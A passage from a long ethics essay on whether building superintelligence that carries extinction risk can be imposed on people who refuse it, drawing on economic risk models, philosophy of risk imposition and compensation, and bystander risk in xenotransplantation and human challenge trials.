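| Risk aversion (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

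Longer lives make such a difference because their value isn't capped as the value of wealth is. They account for nearly all of the last two figures. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and mortality adds another 1%, for a total of 2%. Halving mortality lowers the total to 1.5%, so a person could accept a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, even if AI made nobody richer. This is Bostrom's calculation with more modest numbers. Apart from discounting, it counts every extra year equally. Using Bostrom's curve instead would lower the 25% to about 19%.

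*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considered growth without any gain in lifespan and got even more extreme results. With logarithmic utility, the tolerable extinction risk ran from about 5% to 91%, depending on how fast the economy grew and how patient people were. With γ at 2, it was at most about one in 75,000. That is far below Jones's 4.9% for the same γ, mainly because the paper's formula puts people on today's incomes almost at the ceiling already. Jones chose his ceiling to fit the value that Americans place on a year of life, which makes his figures more believable, but the gap is large enough that no one should rely on a single number. Under both sets of results, people who want superintelligence for its cures have a better case for running a large risk than people who want it for economic growth.

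### Giving more weight to the worst case

All of these models assume that a rational person maximises expected utility, which means she multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial* (2016) that this is only one of several rational ways to choose.

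A person might prefer a certain $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing because she needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket home, so the second $50 is worth less to her than the first. Or she might value every dollar equally and simply dislike taking chances. The standard theory has to explain both cases by how much each dollar is worth to her. Buchak explains the dislike of chances with a separate "risk function", which measures how much weight a person gives to better but uncertain outcomes. A cautious person might give the better half of the possible outcomes a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, while a bolder person might give it 0.6.

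This can change the limits considerably. The person with 40 years left would have 60 if superintelligence went well. If she weights a chance of survival by its square, so that a 50% chance counts as 25%, her limit falls from 33% to about 18%. If she weights it by its square root, her limit rises to about 56%. In both cases she values extra years equally and believes the same probabilities. Buchak thinks the range of acceptable attitudes to risk is much wider than the standard theory allows, though some attitudes may be too extreme to be reasonable.

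Buchak's practical case is research into a cure for HIV. Steel (2019) explains in *Risks, Benefits, and Taking Participants’ Values Seriously* that existing drugs have made HIV a manageable condition, so the medical risks of joining a trial of a possible cure may outweigh the benefits. Some people volunteer anyway, and Buchak gives several possible reasons. A volunteer may care about helping science, or badly want to stop taking daily pills. They may wrongly believe that the trial is likely to succeed. Or they may know the odds and care more than most people do about the best possible outcome.

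Buchak would have researchers find out whether volunteers accept the risk because of a false belief or a well-informed taste for risk, for instance by asking them about a range of hypothetical medical gambles. Researchers should correct a false belief but respect a well-informed taste for risk. A doctor knows more than the patient about the probabilities, but that knowledge does not settle which probabilities are worth accepting. So Buchak thinks an ethics committee should ask whether some reasonable people would join the trial, and researchers should then screen out volunteers who are too cautious for it to suit them.

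If Buchak is right, calculating that the gamble is bad on average is not enough to show that people willing to take it are irrational. The same is true of people who refuse a gamble that is good on average. Someone who turns down a 5% risk of death, with centuries of life on offer, may have calculated correctly but given more weight to the worst case.

### The Faust parameter

Some people would accept a risk for the sake of knowledge, as well as for longer lives or wealth. In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

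Aaronson's Faust parameter is the risk he would tolerate in exchange for knowledge, but some readers took it for a forecast, as he explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. His actual forecast was similar, about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. Because the Faust parameter concerns knowledge, it cannot be compared directly with limits on the risk to accept for a longer life. Someone might reasonably accept a 2% risk for knowledge and a 20% risk for a longer life.

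Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for every rival company's models. The chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to about 49% after 35 releases, making extinction more likely than survival. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

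This arithmetic treats every release as an independent danger, but a model that closely resembles a harmless one is probably harmless too, and most of the danger may arrive with the first truly superintelligent system. Häggström's warning still applies, because anyone who offers to accept a risk needs to say what their acceptance covers. A patient who agrees to one operation with a 2% death rate has not agreed to 35 of them. Buchak makes the related point that even a keen gambler should not keep buying lottery tickets, since the result of many tickets will be close to the average, which is a loss. Extinction differs from a losing ticket because no further gambles can follow it.

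### What the models leave out

Häggström also points out that nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner collected range from zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky). In a standard model, a person can still decide by averaging the risks she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, she can treat it as 50% and compare that with her limit. Bostrom does something similar in a model with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at the start.

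Uncertainty gives people a reason to find out more before they decide. In that model, developers test the system as they make it safer, and the best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and wait otherwise. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also work only if the danger can be detected before launch, which the treaty's drafters doubt.

The simple model also assumes that everyone who survives gets the benefits, which is uncertain. Superintelligence might leave people alive without curing them, or the cures might be too expensive or arrive too late. Suppose that a survivor with 40 years left has only an even chance of getting the extra 20. Her expected gain is then 10 years, and her limit falls from 33% to 20%. With the prospect of 1,400 years, the limit would still be about 77% even if only one survivor in ten got them. So the case for accepting a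 very high risk depends on the chance of an enormously longer life, which is the benefit with the least evidence.

Most people also care about someone besides themselves. If the man with 9 years left has a granddaughter with 60, and values her years as much as his own, they have 69 years between them without superintelligence and 109 if it succeeds, so his limit drops from 69% to about 37%. Bostrom accepts that such feelings matter but thinks they may roughly cancel out across society, since the young also love their parents and grandparents and might take a greater risk to save them. If the granddaughter valued his years as much as her own, her limit would rise from 25% to about 37%. Bostrom may well be right about society as a whole, but an old person's own life expectancy can still be a poor guide to whether she has reason to accept the gamble.

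Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. He says in a preface that deciding what is best all things considered would mean weighing other important factors. One is the loss of every future generation, which gives anyone who cares about it a further reason for caution. Yet Jones found that concern for the future can raise or lower his limit on acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the limit falls towards zero as people give more weight to the future. If AI also lengthens lives, the limit can rise above 90%, because future people would live longer as well.

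### From a reasonable risk to a risk for everyone

Together, these models give good reason to think that people willing to take the risk need not be irrational. An old or very ill person who believes that superintelligence has a fair chance of curing her could reasonably accept a risk of 30% or more, and so could some healthy people with a higher tolerance for risk. Other people could reasonably refuse a risk of 2%.

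Each of these limits depends on one person's remaining years, how much she values them, how she feels about risk and whom she loves. The models then apply the result to extinction as if only her own death were at stake. Jones acknowledges that his calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual has a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people think the two are not equivalent, and that this could justify lower limits.

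Growiec and Prettner likewise separate a person's willingness to risk death from humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They add that a few heads of AI companies may take this risk on everyone's behalf, and that these executives' past successes suggest they are less cautious than most people. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He was worried to find that selfish people should be willing to accept even higher risks.

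The number of people at risk matters even when the probability is tiny. Many people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for a small convenience. Häggström calculates that the same risk, applied to all 8 billion people, means 8,000 deaths on average. He does not treat this calculation as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh very small chances of enormous losses.

Buchak's rule for HIV trials works because researchers can enrol bold volunteers and turn away cautious ones. Superintelligence would affect everyone, so if a man with 9 years left takes a 50% gamble on it, a woman with 60 years left takes it too, and she loses 20 years of life on average. The gamble is reasonable for him, but that doesn't give him the authority to make it for her.

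## Taking a risk and imposing one on others

People willing to take the gamble must still show that those who refuse it have no claim against being exposed to it. Two long-established principles, one about liberty and one about consent, might seem to help.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's conduct against his will only to prevent harm to others, never merely for his own good. Friends may plead with a man who is drinking himself to death at home, but the state may not stop him. Philosophers call this the harm principle, and it strongly supports premise 1. But Mill meant it to protect only conduct that affects the person himself, or others with their free and undeceived consent. He wrote that an act leaves the province of liberty once it carries a definite risk of damage to someone else, so the principle would not protect the drinker if he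 drove drunk.

The legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* means that a person who consents is not wronged. A boxer cannot sue over a punch he takes in the ring, but a spectator he punches on his way out can. If a superintelligence killed everyone, the maxim might imply that its builders had not wronged the people who had accepted the risk, but it would not apply to those who had refused it.

Both principles protect people who accept a risk for themselves, but neither permits them to impose it on others. People willing to take the risk could reply that a risk is not yet a harm. If superintelligence goes well, those who refused the risk will be alive and probably healthier, so they may seem to have no grounds for complaint. They would have none if people had a right only against being harmed, and not against being exposed to risk.

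### The sleeper who is never hurt

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, describes a woman who goes into her housemate's room at night and plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun does not fire, and the woman never plays again. If the housemate never finds out, nobody has been hurt or even frightened, yet almost everyone thinks the shooter did something seriously wrong.

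Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, argues that such a case has the usual signs of a violated right: the shooter could not justify the game by how much she enjoyed it, a bystander could have used force to stop her, and a court could punish her afterwards. A refuser who lived through the arrival of superintelligence would be in a similar position to the sleeper. She would be unhurt, and perhaps cured of something, but she could still complain that other people had risked her life without asking her.

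It is harder to explain what the sleeper has lost. In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that risk imposition, exposing someone to a chance of harm she has not agreed to bear, narrows her safe options. A man who lays traps in a field limits where his neighbour can safely walk, even if she misses them all and never learns of them. In Oberdiek's view, she has lost some of her autonomy, although her body and experience are unaffected.

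A reviewer in Jotwell (2013), an online law journal, replied that a risk "limits" someone's options only metaphorically. Bowen adds that the sleeper was not choosing anything, so it is hard to name an option she lost. Playing roulette with a baby is plainly wrong, even though a baby has no autonomy to lose. Bowen concludes that being at risk is rarely or never a harm in itself. He still thinks the shooter's act matters morally, so something other than the harm of being at risk must explain why.

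In one respect Oberdiek's account fits superintelligence better than it fits the sleeper. A neighbour who knows about the traps can walk round the field, but no way of life would be safe from a superintelligence able to kill everybody. But a cure for ageing would give the refusers decades of new options, so counting options does not clearly favour them. Their simpler complaint is that their lives were theirs to risk and nobody asked them. The willing can hardly dismiss this, because premise 1 depends on the same idea.

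Another way to dismiss the complaint is to judge a risky act by how it turns out. In "Imposing Risks" (1983), the philosopher Judith Thomson imagines turning on her stove and, by a freak accident, killing her neighbour. She thinks she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. McCarthy reports in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) that Thomson found it very hard to see what was wrong with judging acts by their actual results, though she did not endorse doing so.

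A government deciding whether to let a company build superintelligence cannot know how the attempt will turn out, so it cannot judge the risk by the result. Judging by results would also imply that a company that built superintelligence without causing harm had wronged nobody, however likely harm had been. According to a Jotwell review of his later book, Oberdiek would judge a risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would have after taking reasonable care to investigate. By that standard, an executive who sincerely believed the risk was tiny would have no excuse if she had avoided looking into it.

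### The everyday-risk objection

The main objection to a right against having risks imposed on us is that it would forbid almost everything we do. Any driver might hit a pedestrian, and Smith points out that even making toast has some chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, thinks this objection might defeat such a right unless someone can say which risks are large enough to count.

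Imposing risk on others is an especially awkward problem for people who think that rights come before social benefits. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. He could find no principled limit on expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability), because the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. He also observed that a railway can put passers-by in as much danger as compulsory Russian roulette, if the gun has enough chambers. A society might allow trains and forbid roulette because trains are more valuable, but Nozick did not see who would be entitled to decide this without a state.

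Thomson rejected a general right against risk, partly because it would mean that a careful driver infringes the rights of everyone she passes. McCarthy accepts that conclusion but argues that it is harmless, because rights are not absolute. Suppose a man suddenly needs a drug to stay alive, and his neighbour, who is away, has plenty of it. If he takes a little, he infringes her property right and owes her for the drug, but he does nothing wrong. If she needed the drug to save her own life, taking it would be wrong.

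McCarthy applies the same reasoning to risk. A driver infringes other people's rights so slightly that the ordinary benefits of driving are enough to justify it. Speeding normally isn't justified, but it might be if the driver is taking a badly injured person to hospital. The greater the risk, the more good it must do, and some are so great that no amount of good would normally be enough.

This answers the objection well, because it explains why a right against risk need not stop people from acting. It also means that having such a right isn't enough to make the refusers' case, since some benefits might outweigh it. Philosophers disagree about what makes an ordinary risk acceptable, and their disagreement matters a great deal for superintelligence. An extinction risk of 10%, at the low end of Hinton's range, is like firing a ten-chamber revolver with one bullet at everyone on Earth, whereas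 a risk of one in a million is roughly a person's chance of dying on a car journey of a few hundred kilometres.

### Setting a threshold

The simplest proposal is that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. No one suggests a threshold near 10%. McCarthy uses one in 100,000 as an illustration and Smith uses one in 500,000, though neither defends his number. By either standard, the refusers would have a right against the 10% risk but not the one-in-a-million risk.

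A threshold on the risk to each person doesn't account for how many people are exposed. In McCarthy's example, a man can dump a dangerous chemical in a pond, which gives his neighbour a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, or pour it into a river, which gives a million people a one-in-a-million chance each. A threshold between those two figures would forbid the pond and allow the river, even though the river would kill one person on average, 100,000 times the expected deaths from the pond. The same threshold would allow a one-in-a-million extinction risk, which Häggström calculated as 8,000 expected deaths.

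Extinction also differs from the river in how the deaths are distributed. If the million people's risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them dies, and almost no chance that many do. With a one-in-a-million extinction risk, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Jones noted that many people think such a risk is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, which gives them a reason to set a lower threshold for it.

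A threshold for acceptable risk is hard to defend even when only one person is in danger. Smith imagines a man who picks a revolver at random from an enormous set, only one of which is loaded, and fires it at a sleeper's head. With enough revolvers, the sleeper is in less danger than from a neighbour's toaster, yet the game still seems wrong. McCarthy would explain this by the man's intention, since a roulette player aims to impose a risk and a driver only foresees one. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken and who plays the game because somebody has promised him toast. This man aims only to get the toast, but his act is hardly any better. Similarly, executives of AI companies do not want extinction, but their good intentions would not by themselves entitle them to accept the risk on other people's behalf.

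Smith suggests that a right against risk depends on whether the harm would need a special explanation. The sleeper's death would not need one, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If a toaster killed the neighbour, people would want to know about the wiring, and why nobody had put out the fire. Smith calls a risk "normic" when it is measured by how abnormal the harm would be, with less abnormal harms counting as higher risks. He thinks people may have a right against high normic risks, however improbable the harm is.

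On this view, whether the refusers have a complaint depends on why the probability of extinction is what it is. Scher and colleagues argue that training gives engineers no way to set a system's goals, so a superintelligence with deadly goals would need no special explanation. If that is right, the refusers have a complaint even at one in a million. But suppose engineers had understood the system thoroughly and built several independent safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once. Extinction would then be more like the toaster fire, and the refusers might have no right against it. People reasonably want to know whether anything is keeping them safe, and Smith's suggestion accounts for this in a way that a bare probability does not. It is less convincing as the only test, because a 10% risk of death is alarming whatever the explanation. Smith allows that people might also have a right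 against high probabilities.

### Weighing the benefits

On McCarthy's sliding scale, a one-in-a-million risk of death would be easy to justify if superintelligence were likely to cure major diseases. At 10%, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, and the benefits would have to outweigh that by a wide margin. McCarthy thinks that preventing harm may count for more than other benefits, which supports the case of people willing to take the risk, since cures prevent deaths. But he also says that exposing someone to high levels of radiation normally can't be justified, and a one-in-ten chance of being killed seems at least as serious. Because he leaves it to intuition to weigh harms against benefits, his account makes a 10% risk very hard to justify but doesn't strictly rule it out.

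The total good is also a poor guide if it all goes to people other than those at risk. A factory that enriched a city by endangering one village would be hard to justify, even if the city gained more than the village lost. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore looks at what each exposed person gets in return. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. He argues that others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because the people drivers endanger can also drive and eat food transported by lorry.

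The legal scholar Charles Fried earlier described such an arrangement as a pool of risks, in which everyone gains the freedom to impose normal risks by letting others do the same. Nozick thought this practical but not entirely fair, since a child killed by a car has borne the risks of the pool without getting the freedom to drive.

The best argument available to the willing is that a cure for ageing would help the refusers too. At a 10% risk, even the refusers with most to lose might gain. If success would add 20 years, as before, the woman with 60 years left could expect 0.9 × 80, or 72, years with superintelligence, 12 more than without it. She would still live longer on average as long as a survivor had a better than one-in-three chance of actually getting the extra 20 years. If the risk were one in a million, almost any prospect of a cure would be enough.

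Hansson also requires the system to be equitable, and the comparison with driving is weaker on this point. Drivers endanger one another in much the same way, but a handful of companies would impose nearly all of the risk from superintelligence. People who refuse the risk would get no comparable freedom, and those with the most years left would have the most to lose. Companies could make this fairer by guaranteeing everyone the cures, but the risk would still not be mutual.

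Even if the gamble is good for the refuser, that does not justify imposing it on her. Suppose an operation had a 10% chance of killing her and would otherwise add 20 years to her life. A surgeon who thought the odds favourable would still wrong her by operating after she had refused. People willing to take the gamble claim the same freedom to decide about their own lives, whatever others think of the odds. They cannot then ignore the refuser's decision because they have calculated that she would benefit.

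A refusal is decisive in the surgeon's case, but not in every case. A man who never uses cars and wants them banned still has to live with other people's driving, because banning cars would be enormously inconvenient and the danger to him is small. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash is about 1%, spread over decades and partly under the person's own control. A 10% risk from a single project is ten times as large, and the person refusing it could not reduce it by being careful.

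Longer lives might make people less willing to tolerate the risk of each other's driving, since anyone killed in a crash would lose centuries instead of decades. *Life in Over-abundance* (Bhattacharya and Simpson, 2014) quotes a prediction by Aubrey de Grey, a prominent campaigner for curing ageing, that governments will outlaw driving as too dangerous for others once science succeeds. Refusers who expect a safer superintelligence later could object to an early launch on the same grounds, because it would risk all the extra years they hope to gain by waiting.

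### Who could pay for an extinction

Most legal systems deal with everyday risk through compensation. A driver owes nothing to the people he passes safely, but if he negligently hits someone, he or his insurer pays. McCarthy argues that this arrangement compensates people for the risk itself, because someone guaranteed full compensation loses nothing by being exposed, whether or not the harm happens.

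McCarthy compares paying people only for harm that occurs with paying everyone in advance for each risk they bear. With a one-in-10,000 risk, paying in advance requires 10,000 payments for every one that would otherwise be due. The payer also has to know the probability of harm to set the price. Paying only after harm occurs avoids that problem, because the victim receives the same sum however unlikely the accident was. This would be a great advantage with superintelligence, since nobody knows how likely it is to cause harm.

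But the arrangement cannot work for extinction, because there would be no one to pay and no one to receive the money. This is true whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or 10%. Nozick acknowledges that compensation is imperfect even for a single death, but suggests that a person could get some benefit by selling, while still alive, the right to any payment due on her death. A right to be paid after an extinction would be worthless, since no court would exist to enforce it. Nozick also observes that if a harm cannot be compensated, a rule that allows it only with compensation amounts to a ban.

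Paying people in advance is at least possible. Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of an average American's life puts 40 remaining years at $10 million. Compensating people for a one-in-a-million risk of losing those years would then cost $10 each, or $80 billion for 8 billion people, which the largest technology companies could raise. A 10% risk would cost $1 million each, or $8 quadrillion in total, which is about 70 years of world economic output. Valuing lives at a tenth of the American figure would reduce that to about seven years of output. Both estimates for the 10% risk are probably too low, because many people who would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death would refuse any sum for a one-in-ten chance.

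The willing might reply that the cures are the compensation. On McCarthy's account, a benefit compensates someone for a risk if the two together leave her prospects as good as they would have been with neither. The woman who gains 12 years on average would then have received compensation before the launch. This position is coherent, but it turns compensation into the argument from shared benefit, with the same weakness. Nozick's discussion of compensation shows why it matters who sets the amount. If one person may take what she likes from another and compensate him just enough to leave him no worse off, she keeps all the gains of the exchange and he never gets to bargain. A refuser who might have asked for better safeguards, or for ten more years of research, would have to accept whatever the builders thought was enough.

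The people a ban restricts might also be owed compensation. Nozick considers someone with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive, even though he might never have hurt anyone. This puts him at a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars, so Nozick thinks those who gain safety from the restriction must compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis. In Nozick's view, they owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who has to give up an unusually dangerous process. He makes a tentative exception if the process is the only way someone can earn a living.

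An AI company that had to stop building superintelligence would be like the manufacturer, since it could sell something else. A dying patient hoping for a cure has a better case, because she may have no other chance of survival. Her case does not fit Nozick's argument perfectly, because he compares a person's situation with what is normal, and nobody yet has access to life-extending AI. Still, it would be reasonable for people made safer by a ban to pay more for medical research, including narrow medical AI, on behalf of those who lose their best hope. This duty to soften the ban's effects would not give the patient a right to have the ban lifted.

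### Where the tests disagree

The table sets out what each test implies if the probability is known and the cures are likely to work.

| Test | Extinction risk of 10% | Extinction risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each person | Not permitted | Permitted under the thresholds used as illustrations |
| McCarthy's sliding scale | Very hard to justify | Permitted |
| Smith's need for a special explanation | Depends on what prevents extinction | Depends on what prevents extinction |
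| Shared benefit, measured in years | Permitted if enough survivors get the cures | Permitted |
| Compensation after the harm | Impossible | Impossible |
| Payment in advance | Unaffordable | Affordable |

If the risk is one in a million, the people willing to take it have a good case. The only test they clearly fail is compensation after the harm, and it would be strange to forbid a nearly safe cure for ageing because nobody could pay damages if it went wrong. But their case depends on the risk really being that low. In 1945 the Manhattan Project physicists had to consider whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Häggström recounts that three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The project had gone ahead anyway. Physicists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the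 atmosphere, but those in charge did not know that when they risked everyone's life.

At 10%, only shared benefit clearly favours the willing. The tests conflict because a threshold protects the refuser from a large danger whatever she might gain from it, while the calculation in years accepts the danger if the gain is large enough. The threshold is the better guide when someone has refused, since she may not want the gain on those terms. The calculation would carry more weight if nobody could find out what she wanted, as with an unconscious patient, but the refusers can say no.

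Yudkowsky and Soares judge a risk mainly by who is exposed to it. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on their book's website, they rank gambling with one's own life as the least serious, followed by gambling with customers' lives, bystanders' lives and the whole human species. If an invention endangers only volunteers who understand the dangers, they would leave the decision to the volunteers. They also accept some risks to bystanders. They think London was right to burn coal during industrialisation, although the smoke gave many people lung cancer, because living standards rose so much.

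Their ranking is more persuasive because they accept the coal, which shows that they do not simply reject progress that hurts people. They also need a reason for treating the species differently from a very large number of bystanders, and on that page they give little beyond the size of the stakes and the poor odds. One reason is that Londoners survived the smoke as a society, so they could learn what it did to their lungs, pass laws against it and enjoy the wealth it had helped create. After an extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake or benefit from it.

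The ranking sets no threshold for acceptable risk to the species, so someone who accepts it could still allow the one-in-a-million case. It does explain why a volunteer's consent counts for much less when an invention endangers everyone than when it endangers only volunteers. At a 10% risk, people willing to take it would have to argue that superintelligence would benefit those who refuse enough to justify overriding their refusal.

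## Medical treatments that put bystanders at risk

A patient who receives a pig's kidney may save her own life, but she might also catch a pig virus and pass it on. This risk to others makes xenotransplantation, the transfer of live animal cells, tissues or organs into people, a closer analogy to superintelligence than taking an experimental cancer drug under a right-to-try law, which endangers only the patient. Doctors and ethicists have argued since the 1990s about when a very sick patient may take this kind of risk.

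### A virus in every pig

Surgeons turned to animal organs because too few people donate their own. Thirteen Americans died each day in 2001 waiting for a transplant. Pigs breed quickly and have organs of a suitable size, but all pigs carry porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs) in their DNA. In 1997 researchers showed that these viruses can infect human cells in the laboratory. Transplant patients take drugs that weaken their immune systems, so a virus might adapt to humans inside one patient and then spread to other people.

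The FDA halted all trials of pig tissue on 16 October 1997. According to the US Public Health Service's *PHS Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2001), before trials could resume, companies had to develop tests for the virus in both the tissue and its recipients, and explain the laboratory findings in their consent documents. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* reports that the suspension lasted five months.

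Fritz Bach, a transplant researcher at Harvard, thought better tests were not enough. In January 1998 he and six public health experts and bioethicists called for a moratorium on xenotransplantation trials. He did so even though he worked on xenotransplantation himself and consulted for the drug company Novartis, according to The Pharma Letter's *Moratorium In Xenotransplantation Urged* (1998).

Seachrist, who covered a federal workshop on the subject for the trade publication BioWorld, reported that Bach called xenotransplantation the inverse of immunisation. Vaccination protects the population, although a few individuals react badly, whereas a pig organ may help one individual while putting the population at risk. Since the public would bear the risk, Bach wanted a public process through which it could consent, and he did not think educating people about the danger was a substitute.

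Daniel Salomon, a medical researcher on a panel at the workshop, said he agreed with everything in Bach's paper except the conclusion. He saw no need to stop trials for a public discussion that was already under way. The government roughly agreed with Salomon and let small trials proceed under FDA supervision. In 1999, a study of 160 patients who had been in contact with pig tissue found no PERV infection in any of them.

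Regulators could not know that the risk was tiny just from finding no infections among 160 patients. If each patient had had a 1.9% chance of infection, there would still have been about a 5% chance of finding none, since 0.981¹⁶⁰ is about 0.05. Regulators also relied on being able to detect an infection early and stop it from spreading.

### Monitoring for life

People who take part in medical research may normally withdraw at any time. Under US rules, researchers must then stop examining them and taking samples for the study. This right is hard to reconcile with xenotransplantation, because a virus might stay hidden for years. The US Public Health Service therefore emphasised that recipients need to comply with long-term or lifelong surveillance, whatever happens to the trial or the transplant. Recipients may still need monitoring after the organ is removed, according to *Clinical and ethical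 considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* (2026). The FDA recommends that recipients, and anyone repeatedly exposed to their blood or saliva, not donate blood.

Some ethicists have proposed that xenotransplant recipients sign a "Ulysses contract", giving consent they cannot later withdraw. The virologist Joachim Denner rejects the idea in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* (2026). Psychiatrists use such contracts for patients who expect to lose their judgement temporarily, whereas a transplant patient who changes her mind may be thinking clearly.

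Denner believes that the conflict disappears in practice. Transplant patients need drugs and check-ups to stay alive, so they will keep seeing their doctors. If they stop, they will lose the organ and die, and will then be no danger to anyone. The argument is convincing for hearts but less so for kidneys, because a patient whose pig kidney fails can go back to dialysis. She might then stop seeing the transplant team while still carrying a virus. Patients can outlive these organs. Kuta (2026) reported in *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive* that Tim Andrews' pig kidney kept him off dialysis for a record 271 days and served as a bridge to a human transplant.

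A more workable answer is to let patients leave the research while their public health duties continue. They would still give up some freedom for other people's safety. Denner cites other ethicists who ask whether doctors are ready to do these transplants at all if the danger is great enough to require lifelong monitoring, and replies that screening has improved enormously.

### The trials of 2025 and 2026

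American surgeons at first gave pig organs to living patients only under the FDA's expanded access rules, but regulators have now begun to allow formal trials. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA has approved several limited studies of pig kidneys and a first trial in which a pig liver supports a patient from outside the body. *Advancing cardiac xenotransplantation* (2026) describes a planned heart trial, EXPRESS, that will enrol people aged 50 or over with end-stage heart failure and no treatment left.

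Safeguards have already failed once, when the first living patient to receive a pig heart also received a pig virus, porcine cytomegalovirus, which contributed to his death. Denner blames an unsuitable screening method and says that suitable ones had been available since 2016. This virus does not infect human cells, so it did not threaten anyone else. But the case is a reason not to assume that a team will use a safeguard correctly just because one exists.

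Hawthorne and colleagues drew on about 40 specialists whom the International Xenotransplantation Association had brought together from 14 countries. They know of no case in which a porcine endogenous retrovirus (PERV) has infected a patient. They want breeders to keep donor pigs in closed herds free of listed pathogens, and independent boards to have the power to stop a trial. They call long-term monitoring of recipients "non-negotiable". Some of them founded or advise companies in the field, so their confidence calls for some caution.

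These are recommendations, and governments make the binding decisions. In the United States, a trial needs clearance from the FDA, which expects long-term surveillance and stresses the risk of animal infections. New Zealand also requires permission from its health minister. In 2004 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, urged countries to allow xenotransplantation only where national authorities control and monitor it effectively.

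Hawthorne and colleagues reject requiring the consent of a patient's household or sexual partners for a transplant, because they think the decision belongs to the patient. They would have doctors explain the risks to close contacts instead. Under this approach, even the bystanders in most danger could not veto the transplant unless the law provided otherwise.

The general public has not had the say that Bach wanted for it either. *What does it take to consent to islet cell xenotransplantation?* describes proposals for "collective" or "community" consent and points out that the community at risk is the whole world. In 2025 the transplant association's *Position Paper on the History, Current Status, and Regulation of Xenotransplantation* acknowledged a remote risk of a new pandemic and conceded that public engagement on the trials "has not been systematically undertaken".

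Kögel and Marckmann (2020), in *Xenotransplantation challenges us as a society*, describe a conference at which researchers consulted a group of citizens, who deliberated over three weekends. The citizens concluded that the benefits of xenotransplantation outweighed the risks but called for strict regulation. One small group cannot consent for everyone, but its conclusion suggests that well-informed people may accept a small shared risk to help patients they will never meet.

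### Infected volunteers and modified insects

Some studies endanger bystanders without treating anybody. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, often to test a vaccine. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes how researchers in London infected volunteers with Covid-19 in March 2021.

In 2016 American scientists proposed a trial that would deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus, which can cause severe birth defects. Volunteers might have passed it on through sex, pregnancy or mosquito bites. An expert panel chaired by the bioethicist Seema Shah concluded that the risks to bystanders were reasonable only if researchers could reduce them to "near-zero". Bystanders usually cannot know about such risks, protect themselves or consent.

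The panel accepted that a Zika trial could be justifiable in principle, according to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. It advised against this one because it might not have produced a vaccine much sooner than the field trials that others were already planning. The panel wanted to know how much taking this risk would add to what safer research could achieve, and it did not treat volunteers' willingness or the importance of a vaccine as decisive.

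Two years later, members of the panel published their wider concerns in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018). In UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, Shah explained that the boards that review research have a duty to protect participants, but that for bystanders "no one is on the hook". Her group proposed that funding agencies refer the most worrying studies to special panels, which would publish their opinions. Research has already harmed a bystander. In some HIV studies, participants stop taking the drugs that control the virus, to see whether it returns, and *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* introduces a case in which a participant's sex partner was infected.

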